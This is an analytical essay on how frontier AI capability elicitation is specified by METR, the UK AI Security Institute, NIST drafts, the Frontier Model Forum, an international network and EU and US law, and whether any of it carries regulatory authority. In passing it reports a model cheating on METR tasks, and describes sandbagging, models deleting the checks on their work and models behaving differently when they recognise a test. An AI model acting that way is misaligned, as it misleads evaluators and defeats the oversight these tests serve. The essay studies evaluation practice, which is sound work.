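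The same report shows how hard the first declaration is to make. METR did only basic elicitation on DeepSeek-V3, spent less time on it than on other models, and said that nobody can prove an elicitation technique could not be improved. It speculated that much more effort would not significantly change its results, but elsewhere speculated that basic training for agent work might significantly increase the model's abilities. A tester who believed the second statement would struggle to declare that there was no easy route to a large improvement.

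METR had no development set for a separate group of AI research tasks, and its general development set had not transferred well to that kind of work, so it did less elicitation on them. Splitting tasks into development and test sets depends on having enough suitable tasks, and these will often be scarcest in the specialised fields where a regulator would most want a thorough test.

METR has also depended on developers for information that its testers could not obtain themselves. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks against seriously underestimating the model's capabilities relied on OpenAI's assurances that METR had not missed any elicitation techniques. Testers vouch for their own effort under the 2024 guidelines, but in this case OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, vouched for part of that effort.

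By 2026, successes had become as hard to classify as failures. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes METR's evaluation of a model that sometimes cheated on its tasks. METR now calculates the horizon as the time humans take to complete tasks that a model can complete half the time. It got 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. The 2024 guidelines have a long procedure for failures that hide an ability, but only a few lines on successes that don't demonstrate one.

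### The UK institute's protocol

The UK AI Security Institute published its protocol on 16 July 2025 in *Science of Evaluations*, its series of posts on testing methods. A team at the institute had spent two months standardising how colleagues ran elicitation experiments, so that they could reproduce and compare one another's results. The institute published the team's checklist of these practices alongside the post.

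AI Security Institute researchers use the checklist across their work on hacking, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Their techniques, described earlier, range from better prompts and tools to copies of a model that debate one another's answers.

The first of the checklist's three aims is scientific rigour. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a small pilot before the main experiment. The baseline matters because a score of 65% after elicitation is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model scored 20% or 60% before it. Researchers also guard against data leakage, which occurs when information from the final test gets into the development work.

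The second aim is to share knowledge within the institute. Researchers use common formats and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, mainly so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. A regulator could also use a company's negative results to see how many methods it tried, which a report of only the best method would not show.

The third aim, "elicitation craftsmanship", covers much of the same ground as METR's guidelines. It involves finding and fixing egregious failures, making sure the model has appropriate tools, and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. This last task has no obvious stopping point, since there is always another way to phrase a prompt. METR's list of five causes may be arbitrary, but it at least gives testers a fixed number to work through.

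The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as "evolving norms" and has set up a working group to coordinate them. This is sensible for a research team whose members can ask one another what the current norm is, but a company facing an inspector would need to know which version applied on the day it ran its test. The institute wrote its checklist to improve its own experiments, though it hoped the checklist would become a foundation for practice elsewhere.

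UK AISI had listed no revised protocol on its blog by late October 2026, although it had added related tools. One of them, optstop, keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This resembles METR's rule about repeating runs until the margin of error clears the threshold. Optstop helps a tester measure a given set-up efficiently, but it can't show whether a better scaffold would have produced a higher score.

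### Dividing the test items

The UK protocol is also a source for a three-way division of test items, a finer version of METR's split between development and test tasks. The percentages come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which refers readers to the UK protocol for more detail:

- The exploratory set has about 2 to 5 items, which the tester uses to try things by hand and see how the model behaves.
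- The tuning set typically has 70–80% of the items, and the tester uses it to improve prompts, settings and other elicitation choices.
- The evaluation set typically has the other 20–30%, and the tester uses it only for the final reported score.

No item may appear in more than one set, and the tester should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. The network considers tuning on the evaluation set one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It calls the percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of items in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more than their share of the total.

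The size of the evaluation set matters just as much for a safety decision. With 1,000 questions, a tester could use 5 for exploration, 795 for tuning and 200 for evaluation. If the model's true success rate were 50%, its score on the 200 questions would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With the 20 hacking tasks from the earlier example, the same approach might leave 2 for exploration, 14 for tuning and 4 for evaluation. A model that could solve half of all such tasks would have a 31% chance of solving at most one of the four, so it might look much weaker than it is.

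The network wrote its guidance mainly for tests in which software grades a model's answers to set questions, so the percentages suit large question banks better than small sets of long tasks. Testers of agents can avoid using most of their few tasks for tuning by building a separate test suite, as METR did.

Similar tasks can also undermine the split between tuning and evaluation sets. METR groups tasks with a similar set-up and scoring system into families. Its web-hacking family might include two different attacks on websites that require the same skills. If a tester put one in the tuning set and the other in the evaluation set, practice on the first would raise the final score even though no item appeared twice. Keeping each family in a single set would prevent this. The international network asks testers to record how they allocated items and why, which would at least let a reviewer find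 the problem.

METR and the network also differ on what testers may do after the final run. The network tells testers who find a bug or other problem to document it and consider rerunning the affected part. METR would also let them count a spurious failure as a success without another attempt. For the invented model with 45 successes in 100 runs, a tester would probably report about 56% under the network's approach and could report 65% or 75% under METR's.

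## What do NIST, the Frontier Model Forum and the international network tell testers to do?

NIST has written three documents relevant to elicitation, all of them drafts. One covers the deliberate misuse of AI models, one covers automated benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers), and the newest covers measuring how much a model helps its users. The Frontier Model Forum has described how its member companies test for dangerous capabilities. The international network has published the guidance for independent testers that recommends the three-way split of test items.

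### NIST on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in 2025. The document's voluntary guidelines are mainly for the original developers of foundation models, which are large models that other people can adapt to many purposes. They cover the risk that someone will deliberately use such a model to cause harm, for example by making a chemical weapon or attacking a computer network, but not the risk of accidents.

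The guidelines have seven objectives, starting with identifying how people might misuse the model and ending with disclosing how the developer managed the risk. Testing falls mainly under the fourth objective, measuring the risk. The draft also has appendices on the characteristics of measurement tasks and on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

The draft covers models that somebody could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks well, so a developer can't rely on the score of the model as released if a little fine-tuning would raise it. It also addresses only the additional risk that a model introduces. A capability score alone can't measure that, because the tester also needs to know what a person could do without the model, using a search engine or other existing tools.

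The US institute describes best practices for evaluating capabilities as "in flux". It warns that testers may lack the time, resources and rare expertise of a real attacker, and that imitating one too closely could be dangerous or unethical. Tests can also overestimate or underestimate the danger. A model's performance on one task may poorly predict its performance on a related one, and an inexpensive benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm.

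The recommended practices are only examples, and each organisation may meet the objectives in whatever way it considers proportionate to the risk. Organisations could therefore use circular arguments to justify light testing.

The comment period ran until 15 March 2025, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024). NIST appears not to have published a final version since.

### NIST on automated benchmarks

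The second draft, AI 800-2, is closer to a testing manual. NIST's 30 January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as a set of preliminary best practices for evaluating language models and AI agents. CAISI wrote the draft for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at independent testing organisations. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful when time, expertise or other resources are short, but says they cannot meet every testing objective. CAISI expected to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of test later.

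The draft follows a test from start to finish. The tester defines an objective and selects benchmarks, then runs the test, then analyses and reports the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists four principles that NIST gives for designing the test procedure:

- Comparability means that the results should support meaningful comparisons, for instance between two models.
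- External validity means that test conditions should resemble real use as far as is practical.
- Cost control means weighing thoroughness against the money and staff time it takes.
- Performance optimisation is NIST's name for capability elicitation.

These principles can conflict. Identical prompts make two models easier to compare, but may suit one much better than the other. Extra attempts may bring out more ability, but they cost more to run. Anyone using the draft for a safety decision would have to decide which principle takes priority. NIST notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on a model's best or worst behaviour. For a dangerous capability, that would mean the best performance a malicious user could get from the model.

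The draft also covers the number of trials per item, debugging and statistical uncertainty. It recommends that testers consider reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. These full records of what a model read, wrote and did during a test would be particularly useful for checking elicitation, because an outsider could see whether the model lacked the ability or misunderstood the instructions.

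NIST asked the public which practices in its draft were already established and which were only emerging, so a regulator cannot read the draft as a list of what competent testers already do. Comments closed on 31 March 2026. The international network still linked to the initial draft in July, and NIST appears not to have finalised it since.

### NIST on uplift

NIST opened the newest draft, SP 2400-801, for public comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) produced the draft.

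"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "AI". The term does not seem to be limited to machines that outperform every human. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST's CAISSI wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes an SI agent as typically a generative model plus scaffolding that gives it tools, which would also describe an ordinary AI agent.

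Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using a model. Researchers usually measure it by giving one group of people the model and another group only existing resources, such as internet search. This measures the additional risk that AI 800-1 is about much more closely than a benchmark does.

Elicitation in an uplift study depends on the participants as well as the testers. A novice who asks vague questions will get less from a model than one with a day's training in using it, so a study with untrained volunteers may understate what a determined criminal could achieve. Small studies are also imprecise. Suppose 5 of 50 volunteers complete a laboratory task without the model and 10 of 50 with it. The success rate has doubled, but the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so it could easily be due to chance.

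### How Frontier Model Forum members test their models

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published on 22 April 2025, is the first in a series of reports on frontier safety frameworks. These are company policies that specify which dangerous capabilities would require extra safeguards. The report is for organisations that apply such frameworks, and mainly describes what the Forum's members do. It covers assessments of whether AI systems can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, carry out advanced hacking, or do AI research on their own. It does not cover third-party assessments or tests of safeguards.

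The Frontier Model Forum describes three common types of assessment:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the company has already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model that was safe enough to release, the company may infer that the new one is safe enough too.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for an ability whose absence, according to experts, now prevents people from causing severe harm. For biological weapons, this might be the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work.
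- A threat simulation runs through a large part of an attack, for example by asking novices to complete a harmless version of the steps with and without the model.

Companies often use relative assessments for weaker models and turn to the more demanding methods when a comparison is inconclusive. They may also run part of a benchmark first, and the rest only if the early results approach a level of concern. The initial run then needs good elicitation, because a misleadingly low score could end the testing.

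Uneven elicitation can make a relative assessment misleading. Suppose a company's staff spent two weeks improving prompts for a model, which then scored 60% on a biology benchmark, and the company judged it safe. The next model scores 55% with plain prompts. It looks weaker, but might reach 75% after the same two weeks of work.

The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to apply prompting techniques, such as showing a few worked examples or having the model reason step by step, consistently across the models they compare. It also advises them to compare models at similar stages of development, run each test several times with varied prompts, and check whether the model saw the test during training. If a score is low, testers should find out whether the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

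Consistency does not guarantee adequate effort, though. A company could follow this advice by using the same poor prompt on both models, and underestimate what both can do. A shared scaffold may also suit one model badly, as METR found with DeepSeek-V3. The Forum does recognise that a model that gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need a separate assessment even if its benchmark scores are lower than an older model's.

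The Forum calls its report a "snapshot" of current practice and says other rigorous methods may be equally valid. That is reasonable for a survey of a changing field, but it would give an inspector little to enforce. A company that had done something different could say that its method also linked evidence to conclusions rigorously.

### Choosing the model's settings

The international network, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, published its guidance when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first best-practice document. The network wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators (testers independent of the developer) and intended it to build on AI 800-2 with more specific advice on subjects such as elicitation.

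The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a more useful position on consistency for safety testing than the Forum does. The network tells testers to score every model's answers in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each model can do. As it points out, a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one.

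Under the network's definition of elicitation, the tester only has to reach a level of ability relevant to the purpose of the test, which is not always the model's upper limit. Someone choosing a customer-service chatbot may care about typical performance, while someone assessing the risk of misuse should aim much higher. The tester must specify the purpose before starting, because a vague purpose would make almost any amount of effort defensible.

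The network gives advice on each of the main settings:

| Setting | What it affects | The network's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | How much randomness goes into the model's choice of words | Document and justify the choice, and expect some variation even at the least random setting |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through a problem before answering | Match it to the purpose of the test and report it with the results |
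| Number of attempts | The chance of at least one success | Choose a way of combining attempts that fits the ability in question, and document it |
| Provider | Which company's computers run the model, and in what form | Record the provider and any known details |
| Safeguards | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests | Record whether they are on or off, justify the choice, and document any attempts to bypass them |

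The provider matters because two companies may offer the same model with different limits on how much text it can read at once. One may also store the weights at lower precision to save memory, which can make the model's answers worse.

Almost all this advice is about recording and justifying choices, and the network sets no minimum for reasoning effort or number of attempts. In the hypothetical hacking test, a tester could report 40% from one attempt per task or 75% from ten, and either would follow the guidance if the method suited the stated purpose and the report explained it. An inspector could check whether the tester had kept the right records, but would have no figure for how much effort was enough.

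### Refusals

Safeguards can change a score as much as extra attempts can. Suppose a model is given 200 chemistry questions, refuses 60, and gets 98 of the other 140 right. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 49%. If it had answered every question and done equally well on the ones it refused, it would have scored 70%.

The two numbers are useful for different decisions. The lower one describes the model with its safeguards working, and the higher one estimates what a user could get by bypassing them. The US institute warns in AI 800-1 that models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply when someone rewords the request or adds text to it. A developer who relied on the 49% would therefore be counting on its safeguards to hold, not on the model lacking the knowledge.

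METR's guidelines would not allow the lower score, because they count refusals as spurious failures. The Forum asks testers to find out whether refusals caused a low score. The network lets testers leave safeguards on if that suits the test's purpose. It says there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals, and recommends looking for them in the test records.

### Keeping records and finding faults

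The network wants testers to record every change they make to a prompt or setting, why they made it, and how it affected the results. They should also list the settings they tried and abandoned. For each run, they should keep the model's full inputs and outputs, the version of the model and test code, and a label showing whether the run was for debugging, tuning or the final score. If another AI model graded the answers, they should keep that model's records too.

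These records would show how much a team had tried and whether it had run the final test twice and reported the lower score. They would not prove that its effort was enough. The network's glossary also describes it as best practice to preregister experiments, which means writing them down and having them approved before starting work on the model. Preregistration would be one way to make a company commit in advance to how it will treat failures under METR's guidelines. A team can't preregister every prompt, because it will think of new ones as it learns how the model fails, but it could preregister a rule for when to stop.

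The network advises testers to begin with small runs and fix any faults before paying for the full test. They should read transcripts, especially those of failed or strange runs, and sort the failures into categories. This is similar to METR's procedure, but the network has no equivalent of METR's rules on which failures to fix and when to stop. It tells testers to watch for several problems:

- The model may cheat, for example by finding the answers online or deleting the checks on its work. The network suggests cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and using another AI model to search the transcripts for cheating.
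- The model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Testers should report any transcript in which the model mentions this, but its silence does not prove that it has not noticed.
- The provider may be running a faulty or weakened version of the model. Testers should compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference.

Comparing results with published scores is a sensible way to catch a broken set-up. It could also mislead an independent tester, because if the developer underestimated the model, an equally poor independent test would appear to confirm the developer's score.

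### How much testing for dangerous capabilities does the network cover?

The network limits its guidance to automated evaluations that already exist. It covers multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions, with software or another AI model grading the answers. It excludes most of the other methods that companies use to look for dangerous capabilities:

| Test | Within the network's scope? |
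|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about viruses | Yes |
| Written answers to laboratory problems, with another AI model as grader | Yes |
| An agent trying to break into a practice computer network | No, although many of the practices apply |
| Specialists judging whether a model can do professional work in their field | No |
| Novices attempting laboratory work with and without a model | No |
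| Testers trying to get past a model's safeguards | No |
| Tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way | No |

The invented hacking test would be outside the scope because the model uses tools to work through a long task. The network refers readers to AI 800-2 and METR's protocol for agent tests, and to guidance from RAND, an American research organisation, for uplift studies. The AI Security Institute says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

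The network's guidance also doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results. Building new tests matters most for the strongest models. The network tells testers to check whether a benchmark is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. If every suitable public benchmark is saturated, a tester needs a harder one, but the guidance doesn't explain how to make it. It also doesn't help testers decide whether a given score, such as 70%, indicates a dangerous level of capability.

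That leaves mostly screening, which the network itself considers a good use of automated tests. If a model does badly on biology questions after thorough elicitation, it probably can't give a novice much expert help with a biological weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping someone do it. The guidance is therefore most useful for ruling out danger from weaker models. The most capable models are likely to score highly, and a company would then need agent tests, expert assessments or uplift studies to judge how dangerous they are.

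Other documents cover parts of that gap. METR has a procedure for agents, AI 800-2 includes agent systems, the Forum describes bottleneck assessments and threat simulations, and SP 2400-801 deals with uplift. A regulator would have to combine several of them, because none covers everything.

### The documents side by side

The documents also differ in how prescriptive they are, from METR's step-by-step procedure to the Forum's description of what its members do.

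| Document | Date | Status in December 2026 | Main audience | Scope | Kind of instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, elicitation guidelines and example protocol | March 2024 | Version 0.1; the protocol is a "beta" | Developers and outside testers | Agents that could do serious harm by themselves | Step-by-step procedure with a stopping rule |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute, AI 800-1 | January 2025 | Second public draft | Developers of foundation models | Deliberate misuse, from planning to disclosure | Voluntary objectives with example practices |
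| Frontier Model Forum, *Frontier Capability Assessments* | April 2025 | Published as a "snapshot" | Organisations applying safety frameworks | Weapons, hacking and autonomous AI research | Description of members' practices, with some advice |
| UK AISI, elicitation protocol | July 2025 | Published, with some parts still "evolving norms" | The institute's own researchers | Elicitation experiments across several kinds of risk | Checklist for running and reporting experiments |
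| NIST, AI 800-2 | January 2026 | Initial public draft | Technical staff at developers, AI users and testing organisations | Automated benchmarks for models and agents | Voluntary practices for designing, running and reporting tests |
| International network, automated evaluation guidance | July 2026 | Published | Independent testers | Existing automated tests, mostly of models without tools | Advice on settings, data, records and debugging |
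| NIST, SP 2400-801 | November 2026 | Initial public draft, open for comment until February 2027 | Testers measuring uplift | How much AI systems increase people's abilities | Draft best practices |

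## Does any of the guidance have authority?

In HSE's strict sense, a standard is good practice only if a regulator has recognised it. Britain has no regulator for frontier AI testing, so none of the seven documents can yet qualify. A future regulator would have to decide which documents to take seriously, and HSE's ranking of sources gives some idea of how it might treat each author.

| Body | Nearest source on HSE's list | Who has to follow its guidance |
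|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Guidance from another government department | Nobody outside the institute |
| NIST | A standards-making organisation, although a foreign one | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum | Guidance agreed by a body that represents an industry | Nobody |
| International network | No exact match; guidance from government departments is closest | Nobody |
| METR | None, unless developers adopt its methods as established practice | Nobody |

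The AI Security Institute has the best claim of the five because it is a directorate of a British government department.

NIST's position is less clear. HSE's examples of standards-making organisations are the British, European and international standards bodies, and NIST is a US government agency. That need not exclude NIST, since ONR already recognises nuclear safety standards from outside Britain. A bigger obstacle is that all three NIST documents are drafts, so NIST could change one after a regulator had recognised it.

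The Frontier Model Forum resembles a trade federation. HSE can recognise a federation's guidance if the federation represents its sector and the guidance is "agreed". Both conditions are doubtful for the Forum. Its four founders are all American, while the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models. A Chinese developer could reasonably say that the Forum had never represented it. The Forum also presents its 2025 report as a field-wide view of emerging practice, which is weaker than a method that every member has agreed to follow. The Forum's earlier brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, calls the science of measuring AI safety "still relatively immature".

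METR is a private nonprofit and represents no industry or profession. Its guidelines could gain authority only if they became established practice among developers or if an official body adopted them. The international network has taken a small step towards adoption by referring testers of agents to METR's protocol.

Established practice would be hard to show, because not all AI companies have published even a safety policy yet. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 20 companies that had signed the safety commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and 12 that had published a policy by December 2025. A published policy also doesn't show that the company elicits capabilities the same way others do.

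### The UK institute's October statement

On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk. It plans to work with developers and others on best practice "that could later inform formal technical standards". Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

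The institute also says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and describes its role as contributing expertise to an industry-wide effort. Before companies had to follow the best practice, at the least a standards body would have to turn it into a standard, and then a law or a regulator would have to require companies to meet that standard. The plan also covers frontier development as a whole, so attention would be divided between elicitation and other problems, such as risks that arise before a model is finished.

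The institute cannot impose requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that its voluntary access to them has come under threat. The Commons committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

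Differing assessments are the most important of these problems for elicitation. Suppose the model in the invented hacking test solves 8 of the 20 tasks with the company's scaffold and 15 with the institute's. The company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves half. The institute can tell the company that it has underestimated the model, but no law requires the company to accept the higher score.

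### What European law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in giving elicitation legal weight. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how companies can meet those duties, and Appendix 3.2 of its Safety and Security chapter covers elicitation. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting.

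*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, summarises the appendix. Companies that sign the Code must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects customers to use it. Examples include changing the amount of computation the model may use during the test, adding scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning the model and improving the prompts.

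This would rule out the weakest version of the hacking test. A company that gave the model a bare prompt and no command line could not plausibly claim to have matched a real attacker, who would have a scaffold and the patience to try again. It is much less clear whether ten attempts would be enough, or whether the company would need fifty and a better scaffold. An official would have to find out what the state of the art was when the company ran its test.

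If METR, the UK institute and the international network all recommended a technique in their published guidance, a company that had never tried it would struggle to call its testing state of the art. The documents could then serve as evidence in a legal dispute, although none of them has legal force.

The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies may show compliance by other appropriate methods. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to models and recalling them.

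A company may depart from the EU code, as it may from a British approved code, but must then be able to show that it met the legal duty in another way. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must demonstrate adequate alternative means of compliance to the Commission. The codes differ mainly in content. HSE usually wants a code to be practical enough for an inspector to compare with what a company has done, but an inspector using the EU code would have to read other documents to know what "state of the art" requires.

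"State of the art" is also a higher bar than good practice, because it can move as soon as one laboratory publishes a better method. That standard may be reasonable for very large developers with skilled testing teams. The Code's chairs assumed when they wrote the chapter that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the chairs also worried that this threshold might soon fail to identify the right models.

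The chairs saw that the Code would need help to stay useful, so they asked the EU's AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply as new developments arise. The AI Office would be well placed to list the elicitation methods it currently considers state of the art. Because the Office helps enforce the Act, its list would have more authority than any of the seven documents.

The Code has no legal force in Britain, but a British regulator could recognise Appendix 3.2 as good practice. The cost to companies would be modest because most developers large enough to matter also sell in the EU. The regulator would have to add its own explanation of what "state of the art" means, or British inspectors would have the same difficulty as European ones.

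### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and best practices on which the industry agrees. A NIST guideline could count as a national standard, an ISO standard as an international one, and perhaps a Frontier Model Forum report as an agreed best practice.

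The Act does not make developers follow any particular document, so a developer could describe its approach to NIST's drafts in two sentences and do very little elicitation. But the state can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that violates its own published framework. If such a developer wrote that it would follow METR's procedure and then skipped the search for spurious failures, it could face that penalty, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less.

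New York's RAISE Act also relies on large developers publishing how they manage severe risks. Such laws can make voluntary guidance binding on companies that choose to commit to it. A regulator that wanted every company to meet the same minimum would need another way to require it.

The guidance's authority will depend largely on how officials apply the Californian law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing that law, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If California's officials began asking developers which elicitation guidance they used and why, the guidance would gain practical importance without any change in the law.

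### Voluntary promises to the White House

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models before release, and the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) stresses that the government invites companies to take part and cannot compel them. Before the announcement, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, had listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary as an open question, along with the review process and the definition of a frontier model.

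*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House disclosed neither the framework document nor the measures it would use, and did not say when companies would start. There may be good security reasons for secrecy, since a public list of hacking tests would help developers train for them and might help hackers. But a company can't follow a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't check whether the tests involve enough elicitation. In its present form, the framework would not meet HSE's requirement that good practice be clearly specified.

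In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Its four points include independent audits and strong internal controls. The commitment is morally rather than legally binding, as the title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* indicates, and Duball calls it self-regulatory.

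According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies have since agreed that each will hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026. Each will also have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

External auditors could give elicitation guidance more influence, because an auditor needs a standard to compare the company's work with. An auditor using METR's procedure could ask for the list of failures and check how the testers had classified each one. An audit based only on the company's internal standards would show whether the company had followed its own rules, which might require very little.

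*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay, which called for a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision and can fine or expel them. An AI body with similar powers could make an elicitation guide binding on its members, unlike the Frontier Model Forum's reports, which are not binding.

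### Formal standards

None of the seven documents is a formal standard from ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. HSE's list of sources includes all four bodies, so a standard from any of them would start with more authority than a blog post or a draft.

NIST is trying to speed up this kind of work. In March 2025 it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early texts that a standards body can develop further, and it chose AI testing as one of the first two topics. NIST (2025) then published an outline and invited comments by 12 September of that year. The remaining steps are a public draft, further revisions, a final draft, and submission to a private-sector-led standards organisation, which can consider the draft as a proposal for a voluntary consensus standard.

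A company could ignore the resulting standard unless a law or contract required compliance. The standard may also give little guidance on how much elicitation is enough. NIST intends the document as a broad framework that helps people design tests for particular systems and fits with existing and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. A framework that must cover both hospital scheduling software and frontier models is unlikely to specify how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task.

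A formal standard could have much more legal effect in Europe. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, companies may rely on the Code of Practice only until a harmonised European standard is available. A company that complies with such a standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers, so a CEN-CENELEC standard on model evaluation could eventually replace Appendix 3.2 as the most important text.

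Formal standards could also be useful under existing British law. HSE says recognised standards give designers, manufacturers and suppliers a realistic framework for meeting their duties under section 6 of the 1974 Act. A recognised standard on AI testing could therefore help the supplier of a factory system show that it had done the necessary testing, though section 6 probably doesn't cover criminal misuse of a general-purpose model.

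### The British position in December 2026

The UK has no AI bill yet. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will introduce dedicated legislation only after it has sought common safeguards through the G20. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

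Some evidence supports the business secretary's worry about losing access to foreign models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot have caused the British delays. If the EU's stricter rules explain the whole gap between the UK and the EU, they affected about 4 in every 100 releases. That could still be serious if those 4 included the models most useful for defending computer networks.

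The amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the most likely exception to the government's approach. If Smith's reading is right, the secondary legislation that follows could name a published elicitation guide or set its own requirements. Either would give legal force to a minimum standard sooner than a G20 agreement could, though only for models the bill covers.

### Is official authorship enough?

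Waiting for a regulator's recognition may seem pedantic when the government's own specialists have already published advice. The institute has tested frontier models for three years, so it has more experience than a new regulator would, and a regulator would probably ask it what to recognise. HSE's enforcement model also allows for "established" standards that no regulator wrote.

Courts can also consider the guidance before it is formally recognised. A judge deciding whether a company's testing was adequate could hear expert evidence about the institute's protocol, and the company would find it hard to explain why it had ignored public advice from the government's testers. If only formal recognition counted, developers could claim that Britain had no standard until Parliament created a body to recognise one, which could take years.

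Before recognising even a good document, HSE has to be satisfied that it takes account of the sacrifice it demands and the benefit it brings. The institute wrote its checklist for its own researchers, so it had no reason to consider whether a small developer could afford the same work, or whether another month of elicitation was worth delaying a useful product.

Setting a minimum level of testing also involves a political choice. If a regulator accepts ten attempts at each hacking task, it takes the risk that fifty would have revealed something dangerous. The Commons committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, must decide which risks society should accept. The institute is well qualified to estimate what the extra forty attempts might find, but it has no mandate to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

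The institute's October statement makes it even harder to treat its advice as binding. It would be unfair to penalise a company for departing from the institute's document when the institute had said it was not trying to mandate anything. The company also could not have known whether officials expected it to follow the UK protocol, the international network's guidance or one of the NIST drafts.

Official authorship is therefore enough to make a document good evidence of what competent testers knew at the time, but departing from it should not count against a company the way departing from an approved code would. In the hacking case, suppose the company allowed only one attempt per task. If an approved code required ten, the company would have to justify the shortfall. With only the institute's protocol as guidance, the court would have to decide for itself how many attempts were enough, probably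 after hearing expert witnesses who disagreed.

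## Do testers agree on what adequate elicitation is?

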